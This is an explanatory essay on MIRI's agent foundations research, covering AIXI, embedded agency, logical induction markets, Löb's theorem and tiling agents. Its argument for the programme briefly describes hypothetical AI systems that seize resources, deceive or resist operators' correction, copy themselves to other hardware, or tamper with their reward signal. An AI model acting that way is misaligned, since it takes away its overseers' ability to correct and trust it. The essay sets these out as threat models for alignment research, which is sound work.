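# Agent foundations as a paradigm for AI alignment, and why few researchers took it up

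## The proposal to base alignment on a theory of idealized agents

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Its proponents pursue it to make the alignment of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed it as a research programme in 2014 and employed most of the people who worked on it. The programme draws on mathematical logic, probability theory and the philosophy of rational choice. Few researchers outside MIRI took it up, and MIRI later withdrew most of its support. People who know the field still disagree about whether the theory or the circumstances were to blame.

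Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. They worried that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal, even one without human vices, would have reason to take resources that people use, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. It would also have reason to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change it. The paper, a MIRI technical report published as a book chapter in 2017, is the founding document of the programme.

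### Expected utility, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

An ideal agent is a mathematical object and not a design for a machine. It receives observations and returns actions, and the theorist usually grants it unlimited computing power, so that what remains is the question of what it ought to do. The standard answer is that it should maximize expected utility. The agent has a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome under each action. It takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average:

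$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The formula does not specify where the probabilities come from. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer for pure prediction, where a reasoner sees a sequence one bit at a time and must forecast what follows. The reasoner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the bits. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs, which represent simpler explanations, count for more. As the data come in, the reasoner discards the programs that contradict them and averages the forecasts of the rest.

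This method is called Solomonoff induction. It guarantees that the total error of its forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any rival program by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the rival's starting weight. If a 100-bit program predicts the sequence well, the reasoner's total error exceeds that program's by at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out the method, because it requires information about the behaviour of all programs, which no program can supply.

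In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the scheme from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, chooses its action at step *k* as follows, where *m* is the last step, *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *U* is now a universal computer that runs the program *q*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

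The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced this history of observations and rewards in response to these actions, as in Solomonoff's rule. The terms to its left alternate between maximizing over the agent's actions and averaging over what the environment might send back, through to the final step. AIXI therefore fully answers the question of how to earn the most reward in an unknown computable environment, given unlimited computation.

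### The agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein accepted AIXI as the right kind of theory but argued that it addressed the wrong problem. They divided the remaining work into three areas. The largest was highly reliable agent design, which sought an agent that would dependably pursue whatever goal it had, even in situations its programmers never foresaw. This area comprised four problems.

The first problem was how to build realistic world-models. Solomonoff's reasoner observes its environment from outside, so any program can count as a possible world. A machine can exist only in worlds that contain it, and nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or rank its members by simplicity. It was also hard to specify goals in terms of a world-model. An agent meant to make diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, has to find carbon atoms in a model that may include only quantum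 fields.

The second problem, decision theory, is how an agent should work out what would happen if it took each of its available actions. An agent must compare these actions to choose well, but a deterministic program will take exactly one of them and provably will not take the others. The problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program that plays against an exact copy of itself will make the same move as the copy, yet an agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays.

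Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but would take too much computation to derive. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated it with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will take. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it cannot represent this uncertainty.

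The fourth problem was Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. An agent that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites itself into one, cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every case, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes that trust hard to justify in formal logic, because a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove the consistency of another system that reasons the same way.

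The agenda's other two headings took up less space. Error tolerance covered agents that tolerate human mistakes, especially corrigible agents, which do not resist correction or shutdown. Value specification covered the choice of goals. Nobody can write out human intentions in full, so a system would have to learn them from examples, which can mislead it. A system that learned from scenes of happy people might conclude that it should build simple animatronics that mimic happiness. Greater intelligence does not remove the problem, because a system could understand what its designers intended without acting on it, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

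The agenda also listed its criteria for choosing problems. A problem had to be tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to hand over to an AI system, and uncrowded, meaning that other researchers were not already working on it. The agenda described program verification as crucial but left it out because an active community already studied it. Choosing uncrowded problems made sense for a small organization that wanted to add something new, but it also meant that the agenda consisted of questions in which established fields had so far shown little interest.

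### The agent inside its world

Four years later Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both at MIRI, restated the agenda around the idea that an agent is part of its environment. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the first of a series of posts, introduced Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper that grew out of the series, contrasted him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, made of the same stuff as her environment and smaller than it.

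Emmy's situation differs from Alexei's in four ways. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of parts. Demski and Garrabrant derived a group of problems from each difference, but warned that the four overlap. They described the result as largely a "refactoring" of the 2014 agenda, and most of the old problems reappear in it.

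| Heading in *Embedded Agency* | The difficulty | Problems carried over from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what "choosing otherwise" means | Counterfactuals, including logical ones |
| Embedded world-models | The agent cannot hold even one exact model of a world larger than itself | Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty |
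| Robust delegation | The agent must hand power to a successor more intelligent than itself | Vingean reflection, value learning, corrigibility |
| Subsystem alignment | Parts of the agent may come to pursue goals of their own | None |

MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) treats alignment itself as a case of robust delegation, since a human who builds an AI system is in the same position as an agent that designs its own more capable successor. The new problem was subsystem alignment. Anyone who searches a large enough space of programs for one that solves a problem may find a program that runs its own search, with a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during the original search. Demski and Garrabrant gave the example of evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

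AIXI cannot serve as a model of Emmy because its results depend on its being a different kind of thing from its surroundings. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains an agent like itself. The known proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Without that assumption, the guarantee about prediction still holds, but an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever and its picture of causes may be wrong. Being impossible to run would not by itself rule AIXI out, because theorists often study things that nobody can run.

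The harm reaches even trivial choices, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent that wants only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to know that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then zero, so calculating the expected value conditional on taking the ten requires dividing by zero. An agent that relies on proofs does worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that the five yields more than the ten, takes the five if it finds one, and takes the ten otherwise. If such a proof existed, the agent would take the five, and the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" would be true only because the agent does not take the ten. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that this circular reasoning is enough for the proof to exist, so an agent with enough time to search finds it and takes the five, and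 more time does not correct the error.

For years researchers mostly assumed, without proof, that AIXI would fail if it treated itself as part of the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair, an agent they call joint AIXI, which expects the same programs to explain both its observations and its own actions. They tested it in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward at each step is a copy of the action just taken, 0 or 1. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never learns this rule, but that rescaling its forecasts so the probabilities add up to one lets it learn every deterministic computable environment. Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose the damaging sequences itself, so its behaviour in practice remains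 an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter preferred an earlier repair from MIRI, which uses a "reflective oracle". This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The oracle lets an agent include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Such an agent still has unlimited computation, and it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. Hutter invented AIXI, and his work on these questions in 2025 is some evidence that they are real. It is weaker evidence that researchers were taking up the paradigm, because MIRI had started from his theory.

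### The argument for the programme

The argument that alignment needs a theory of idealized agents starts from a doubt that engineers will always be able to correct their mistakes after they see them. They normally do, and they have built a great deal without such a theory. Operators can shut down a present-day system and change its code. A system more capable than its operators might copy itself to other hardware or mislead them about its behaviour. For most goals it would have a reason to do so, because a changed system would no longer pursue the original goal.

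If late correction may fail, developers need confidence in a system earlier, and tests alone do not provide it. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features the designers thought relevant would not have shown this behavior.

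The next premise is that small errors in an early design can have large effects later. Soares gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing its length. The choice looked minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. He thought that similarly minor choices in the design of an AI system could make it extremely difficult to align.

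From these premises Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers need a principled account of reasoning before they build a system. The account would have two parts, an exact statement of the problem the system is to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement could begin at once, much as Claude Shannon described ideal chess play in 1950, long before any machine played well. They conceded that ordinary AI research might produce the theory. They did not think this was guaranteed, because flawed methods of reasoning might be good enough to build a powerful system but not to align one.

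To find such problems, MIRI (2015) asked what would remain unsolved if the task were far easier. Its example was a computer the size of Jupiter whose owner wants only as much diamond as possible, and nobody could write the program for it. A program that earns a high score from an indestructible box would be easy to describe. It would try every hypothesis about the box and take the actions that score best. If the box could break, though, the best plan would probably be to open it and alter the score. The diamond-making program needs a model of the world in which it can identify diamond, and no one knew how to construct such a model even with unlimited computation. MIRI concluded that researchers lacked a concept that faster machines would not provide.

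This step is the most open to attack. A critic can accept that late correction may fail and that designers should understand what they build, yet doubt that this understanding requires a theory of ideal agents. A large neural network trained on data may not resemble an ideal agent closely enough for the theory to apply. MIRI itself said it was controversial to claim that solutions to these simplified problems would help with any architecture. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the work, later accepted most of the other premises but doubted this one.

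Soares wanted theory to help alignment in the way that probability theory helps machine learning, where nobody runs a perfect Bayesian reasoner but the idea of one helps people see where a method will fail. Critics sometimes took the aim to be a mathematical proof that a finished system is safe, but he rejected that reading. He did not expect the code of an advanced system to be free of bugs, or anyone to prove it safe before it was worth running, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely result in a system that did not work. Demski and Garrabrant went further, comparing their work to science rather than engineering. They presented embedded agency as a puzzle worth solving out of curiosity, in the belief that alignment would become more manageable once people understood it. They were not predicting that some future system would cause a disaster because it was "bad at counterfactuals".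 Their account is a fair description of how basic research works, but it gave newcomers no direct answer when they asked which failure a given theorem would prevent.

### The name, and what a paradigm would require

"Agent foundations" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense it means the 2014 agenda and its restatement as embedded agency. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a short note on terminology, the name originally covered all three headings of the agenda, but MIRI concentrated on one, highly reliable agent design, and some people came to treat that as the whole of agent foundations. In the broad sense the term means any research into the basic theory of agency, regardless of who does it or what mathematics they use. The distinction matters when judging what became of the programme, because a researcher can abandon the 2014 problems and still work on agent foundations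 in the broad sense.

Whether the programme became a paradigm is a separate question from whether its theorems are true. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his sense, a paradigm is what a scientific community shares: the problems its members think worth solving, the methods they trust and the solutions they take as models. Researchers who share a paradigm can take the basics for granted and work on puzzles they expect to be soluble. In a field without one, rival schools argue over fundamentals, and each author has to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

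In a postscript to the second edition (1970), Kuhn singled out the model solutions and called them exemplars. A student of physics masters Newton's second law by working through the inclined plane, the pendulum and the orbit of a planet, not by memorizing it, and in time comes to see a new problem as another case of a familiar one. Students therefore learn from exemplars what a good question looks like and when to regard it as answered, which they cannot learn from a statement of principles.

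By this measure, the 2014 agenda had an exemplar in AIXI, which showed what a finished answer would look like, but for Alexei rather than Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that they felt they understood how Alexei works and wanted to understand Emmy in the same way. For Emmy they had a list of open problems and some partial results, including reflective oracles. A newcomer could learn from the list what was confusing, but had few worked solutions to imitate. The most ambitious attempt to supply one came in 2016, when Garrabrant and four colleagues published an analogue of Solomonoff induction for logical uncertainty.

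## Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show why ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. If A implies B, the laws of probability make B at least as probable as A, so a reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1+1=2. The same argument forces a probability of 1 on every provable sentence and 0 on every refutable one, however long the proof. A reasoner with limited computing power cannot meet that standard, and the theory provides no other probabilities for it to use until it finds a proof or refutation.

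The usual argument for the laws of probability runs into the same difficulty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose degrees of belief break these laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the person has not worked out can construct such a set, so only someone who knows every consequence of their beliefs is safe. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the Dutch book condition for limited reasoners. Logical induction weakens the condition by protecting the reasoner only against betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can compute.

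### Two partial results

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had already dealt with one part of the problem. It considered a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The second number is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, whose first digit nobody is likely ever to learn. In many mathematical sequences, including the ordinary powers of 3, the first digit is a 1 about 30.1 percent of the time, a pattern called Benford's law. Someone who has to answer quickly should therefore give a probability of about 0.301 to the claim that one of these huge numbers begins with a 1. The paper presented an algorithm that learns such frequencies from the cases it has time to settle, provided that no fast test picks out a subset of cases with a different frequency.

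The algorithm did not guarantee that its probabilities for related sentences would be consistent with each other. It was also unclear whether the algorithm would settle on a probability for a sentence that could be neither proved nor refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues ended by asking whether one machine could learn frequencies and also converge to a coherent set of probabilities. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and, for any sentences A and B, the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

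In 2016, two more MIRI papers addressed the two halves separately. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, dealt with a reasoner that learns logical relations between sentences, such as that two of them cannot both be true, before it can prove either sentence. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, dealt with learning frequencies when the answers may arrive arbitrarily late. Such delays are a serious problem because a learner can make thousands of predictions that all depend on the same unknown fact before it receives any feedback. The two methods could not be combined. Later that year, *Logical Induction* replaced both with a single condition that implies both properties.

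### Markets, traders and exploitation

The condition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 75 cents. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and represents the reasoner's beliefs as they change.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and produces a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n*, the list might contain every sentence that can be proved from Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) in at most *n* characters. The reasoner has to price sentences sensibly long before they reach the list.

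A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of all prices so far, including the current day's. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

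To value a trader's holdings on day *n*, one considers every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the list of proved sentences so far. Call such an assignment a plausible world. If $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ is the trade made on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and $\mathbb{W}$ is a plausible world, the trader's net worth in that world is

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big)$$

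The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. This means the trader risks a fixed sum for a chance at unlimited gains. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Because shares are valued in plausible worlds, a trader can profit from inconsistent prices even if no share ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10, and a trader could exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

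Trading forces prices to match frequencies. Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of sentences, one a day, that take much longer to settle. Ninety percent of them are true, but no fast rule distinguishes the true ones from the false. If the market prices each at $0.50, a trader that buys a share of each pays 50 cents and collects $1 nine times in ten. It gains 40 cents a share on average and is about $400 ahead after a thousand shares have settled. At a price of $0.80, the average gain falls to 10 cents, and above $0.90 a seller makes money instead, so the only stable price is $0.90.

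The trader must also limit its risk, because if it kept buying while it waited for answers, it could run up unlimited potential losses before winning anything. In the proof, the trader never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences, and it buys again only after earlier bets have settled. This makes trading very slow, but the trader's profit still grows without limit as long as the sentences remain underpriced. If a fast rule did pick out the false sentences, another trader could use it to sell those and buy the rest, and the prices would move towards 0 and 1.

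Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of a series of sentences about distant digits of π. The *n*th sentence is the claim that a certain digit is a 7. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, and it grows so fast that the digits soon become impossible to compute in practice. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 10 percent. Much later, once the digit is known, that probability moves to 0 or 100 percent.

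### How the algorithm sets its prices

It is not obvious that any computable market meets the criterion, because the prices must be safe against traders whose orders depend on those same prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, the market would lose money to that trader at every price. The continuity rule excludes this trader, because under the rule any trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

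With many sentences, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Each point of the cube is a list of prices between 0 and 1 for the sentences the trader deals in. The map raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, for each sentence, the trader either makes no trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make money in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n*, so the trader's total gain over all days is at most $1.

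This step protects the market against a single known trader. To cover every polynomial-time trader, the algorithm lists them all, admits the *k*th on day *k*, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. Before combining the orders, it gives each trader a budget of *b* dollars and scales down the trader's orders whenever they could lose more than that in a plausible world. Without these budgets, one trader's losses could outweigh another's winnings. For example, a trader might profit on each batch of shares but make every batch ten times larger than the last, so that its possible losses have no limit.

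It does this for every trader *k* and every whole-number budget *b*, and gives each pair a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the combination. With these weights, all the losses together can never exceed

$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If any one trader could exploit the market, some budgeted version of it would also make unlimited gains, and so would the combination, since the others could cost it no more than $2. But the algorithm chooses prices at which the combination gains at most $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

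The weights resemble those in Solomonoff induction, but each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict the whole sequence, while a trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge. For example, if a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can help correct the market by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, without estimating whether the sentence is true.

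### The main theorems

Each theorem about logical inductors is proved by supposing that the prices lack some desirable property and then describing a trader that would make unlimited money from the defect. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving back and forth between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, because a trader could profit from any lasting violation of the laws of probability. Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1, so the reasoner can still accept any of them as a new axiom later.

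Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a program could give every sentence a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. The more important theorems concern what the reasoner learns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves each case, although the run for input *n* may last far beyond day *n*. The sentence stating that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2 is still quick to write down, so the probability a logical inductor gives it on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

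Good calibration means that about 80 percent of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true. A logical inductor achieves this in the long run if the proportion of true sentences converges. Otherwise, the guarantee is weaker. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each block entirely true or entirely false depending on its own unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, yet if the fourth block is true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far will have been true. For such a series, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The average error does converge to zero on any subsequence sparse enough that earlier answers are known before the next prediction is due.

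The market can also price sentences about itself, because arithmetic can describe any computation, including the one that sets the prices. A logical inductor learns to price statements about its own current prices accurately. It also handles versions of the liar paradox. One version is a series of sentences, each true exactly when its price on its assigned day is below 80 cents. A trader would buy if it could predict that the price would be below 80 cents, and sell if it could predict a higher one. The prices converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. Logical inductors also come to trust their own future prices in a limited sense, which is relevant to the problem of trusting a successor.

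The paper listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Its algorithm has 12 of them. The designers aimed for only two, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and the other ten follow from those. Some of the 17 conflict. For instance, no computable method can both have coherent limiting beliefs and become certain of every universal claim whose instances are all true. The best evidence that resistance to efficient exploitation captures something general about reasoning is that so many separately proposed properties follow from it. The Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory in much the same way.

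### Objections

The most serious objection is that the guarantees concern only the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, according to a theorem in the paper's appendix. A reasoner could therefore set nonsensical prices for its first trillion days and still meet the criterion. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that results of this kind offer little to a reasoner with finite time.

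Better engineering cannot fully remove the difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays close to 1. With such a function, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a low price after the given day. The search would eventually find a proof if the sentence is provable, and a low price would eventually appear if it is not, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. No algorithm can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations, so the function cannot exist.

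"Logical Induction" acknowledged that its algorithm was impractical. The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, and its running time depends on the arbitrary order in which it lists traders and fractions. The paper argued that logical induction should be compared with Solomonoff induction rather than with working software. Solomonoff's method cannot be run, but its idea of weighting many predictors by simplicity and past success is common in machine learning. The framework also allows the market to be restricted to traders that run in linear time, which would make the reasoner faster but less capable.

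This reply answers the complaint about running time better than the complaint about limits. Solomonoff induction's bound on total error holds at every point in the sequence, but logical induction has no comparable bound on how good its beliefs will be after a given amount of work. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, later pursued a rival approach called heuristic estimation, which judges an estimate by the explicit arguments behind it.

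A third objection is that logical induction does not include a method for choosing actions, or even for choosing which questions to work on. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot direct the algorithm towards relevant sentences. "Logical Induction" presented this as an open problem and suggested that a separate decision-making program might consult a logical inductor.

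It is also unclear how an agent should use the prices to compare actions, because bets that depend on an action are called off if the agent does not take it. A trader with a false belief about the ten-dollar bill loses nothing if the agent always takes the five, so the market need not correct the belief. The five-and-ten problem can therefore return in a probabilistic form. The paper listed reasoning about impossible situations as an unsolved problem, giving the example of how a mathematician in 1993 could sensibly have reasoned about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Logical induction made progress on one of the four problems in highly reliable agent design but did not supply the decision theory an agent also needs.

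### Who used the result

Garrabrant and colleagues presented the work to an academic audience in 2017 with *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version without proofs for the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), which brings together computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The new title used the name that specialists in the logic of knowledge already had for the problem, and the paper compared the method with their models of how limited reasoners change their beliefs. It acknowledged that how a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Open Philanthropy counted the result in MIRI's favour in its funding decision that year.

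Publication shows that reviewers outside MIRI found the work competent and interesting, but uptake requires others to build on it. An early extension came from Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician associated with MIRI. Her *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) adapts the market construction to predict observations when the forecaster knows only some of the regularities behind them.

The most substantial work to build on logical induction extends it from beliefs to actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, such as whether to accept a bet on a remote digit of π. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends a choice and promises a certain reward. A rational agent tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the promised reward.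 Testing provides evidence about actions the agent would otherwise never take, which a market cannot get. The paper proves that such agents learn to value unpredictable bets at their average payoff, and it describes the strategies that several agents can settle on when they play a game against one another.

Demski was at MIRI, but Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, and their interest in the problem did not depend on the case for agent foundations. Game theory already has to deal with players who predict one another, and assuming that a player knows every logical consequence of its beliefs leads to contradictions when its environment contains a description of it.

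Another pair of outsiders came to logical induction through prediction markets. In *Betting on What Is Neither Verifiable nor Falsifiable* (2024), Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh of the University of Warwick asked how people could bet on claims that no fixed date or finite check will settle. They proposed an alternative to Garrabrant's method, a betting game between a player who tries to verify the claim and one who tries to refute it. Sudhir also worked with Daniel Paleka and others on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which scores a language model's forecasts by the profit a trader could make from contradictions among them. The test resembles logical induction, but this is weak evidence of influence because Ramsey and de Finetti had proposed the underlying idea almost a century earlier.

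Logical induction had much of what Kuhn required of an exemplar. It solved a recognized problem, and newcomers could learn its method of proof from a few cases and apply it to others. The method is to find a trader that would profit if the theorem were false. It works best for proving further long-run properties of logical inductors, but helps much less with speed, finite-time guarantees or the choice of actions, the problems that mattered most for using the theory in alignment. The 2023 work on bounded rationality made progress on the choice of actions by replacing the market with a different construction. Researchers could therefore extend the result, but few did, and those outside MIRI mostly used it to study rationality or prediction markets without adopting the rest of the agent foundations programme.

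## Self-trust and cooperation between programs

A logical inductor estimates what a computation will do before there is time to run it. This is harder when the computation is another reasoner of the same kind. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that must decide whether to build a successor much like itself. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves such successors, because the result is a repeating pattern of similar agents with similar goals. They found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 is an obstacle for an agent that acts only on mathematical proof. In 2014 a team that included both of them used the same theorem to design programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

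### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) can describe its own proofs, because one can assign a number to every formula and every proof. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that PA has a proof of P, and PA ⊢ P for the fact that it does. Anyone who trusts PA will accept □P → P for every sentence P, since this only means that P is true if PA proves it. Löb's theorem shows that PA itself can rarely take this step:

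$$\text{If } PA \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } PA \vdash P.$$

PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The claim that if PA proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true seems safe, but if PA could prove that claim, it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "If PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1.

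The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed so that PA proves it equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P", or □ψ → P. Now suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P.

1. If PA has a proof of ψ, it also has a proof of □ψ → P, because the two are equivalent. It has a proof of □ψ as well, because it can check the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □P.
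2. By assumption, PA ⊢ □P → P. Therefore PA ⊢ □ψ → P.
3. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
4. PA can check that proof, so PA ⊢ □ψ. Combined with step 2, this gives PA ⊢ P.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its copy

Consider an agent that runs a nuclear reactor and takes an action only after it has proved in PA that the action is safe. Before it builds a faster replacement that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the replacement does will be safe. It knows that the replacement will act only after finding a proof of safety, but it still has to get from "PA proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that step only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each possible action safe in advance, which it cannot do for a replacement faster than itself. The same general argument would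 not even let the agent approve leaving the reactor to itself tomorrow, so the difficulty does not depend on any flaw in the replacement.

One way around the obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger formal system than its successor. The first agent might use PA plus an axiom that whatever PA proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses PA alone, but that successor cannot approve another of its own kind. Adding a hundred layers of such axioms allows about a hundred generations before an agent can no longer approve a successor. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy suggested this remedy in 2016. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents and holding off only because they didn't want to pick a large number. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and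 adding finitely many axioms would avoid the obstacle without explaining it. MIRI had also tried a modular design, in which an agent checks only weak properties of its parts, but quickly found that it did not help.

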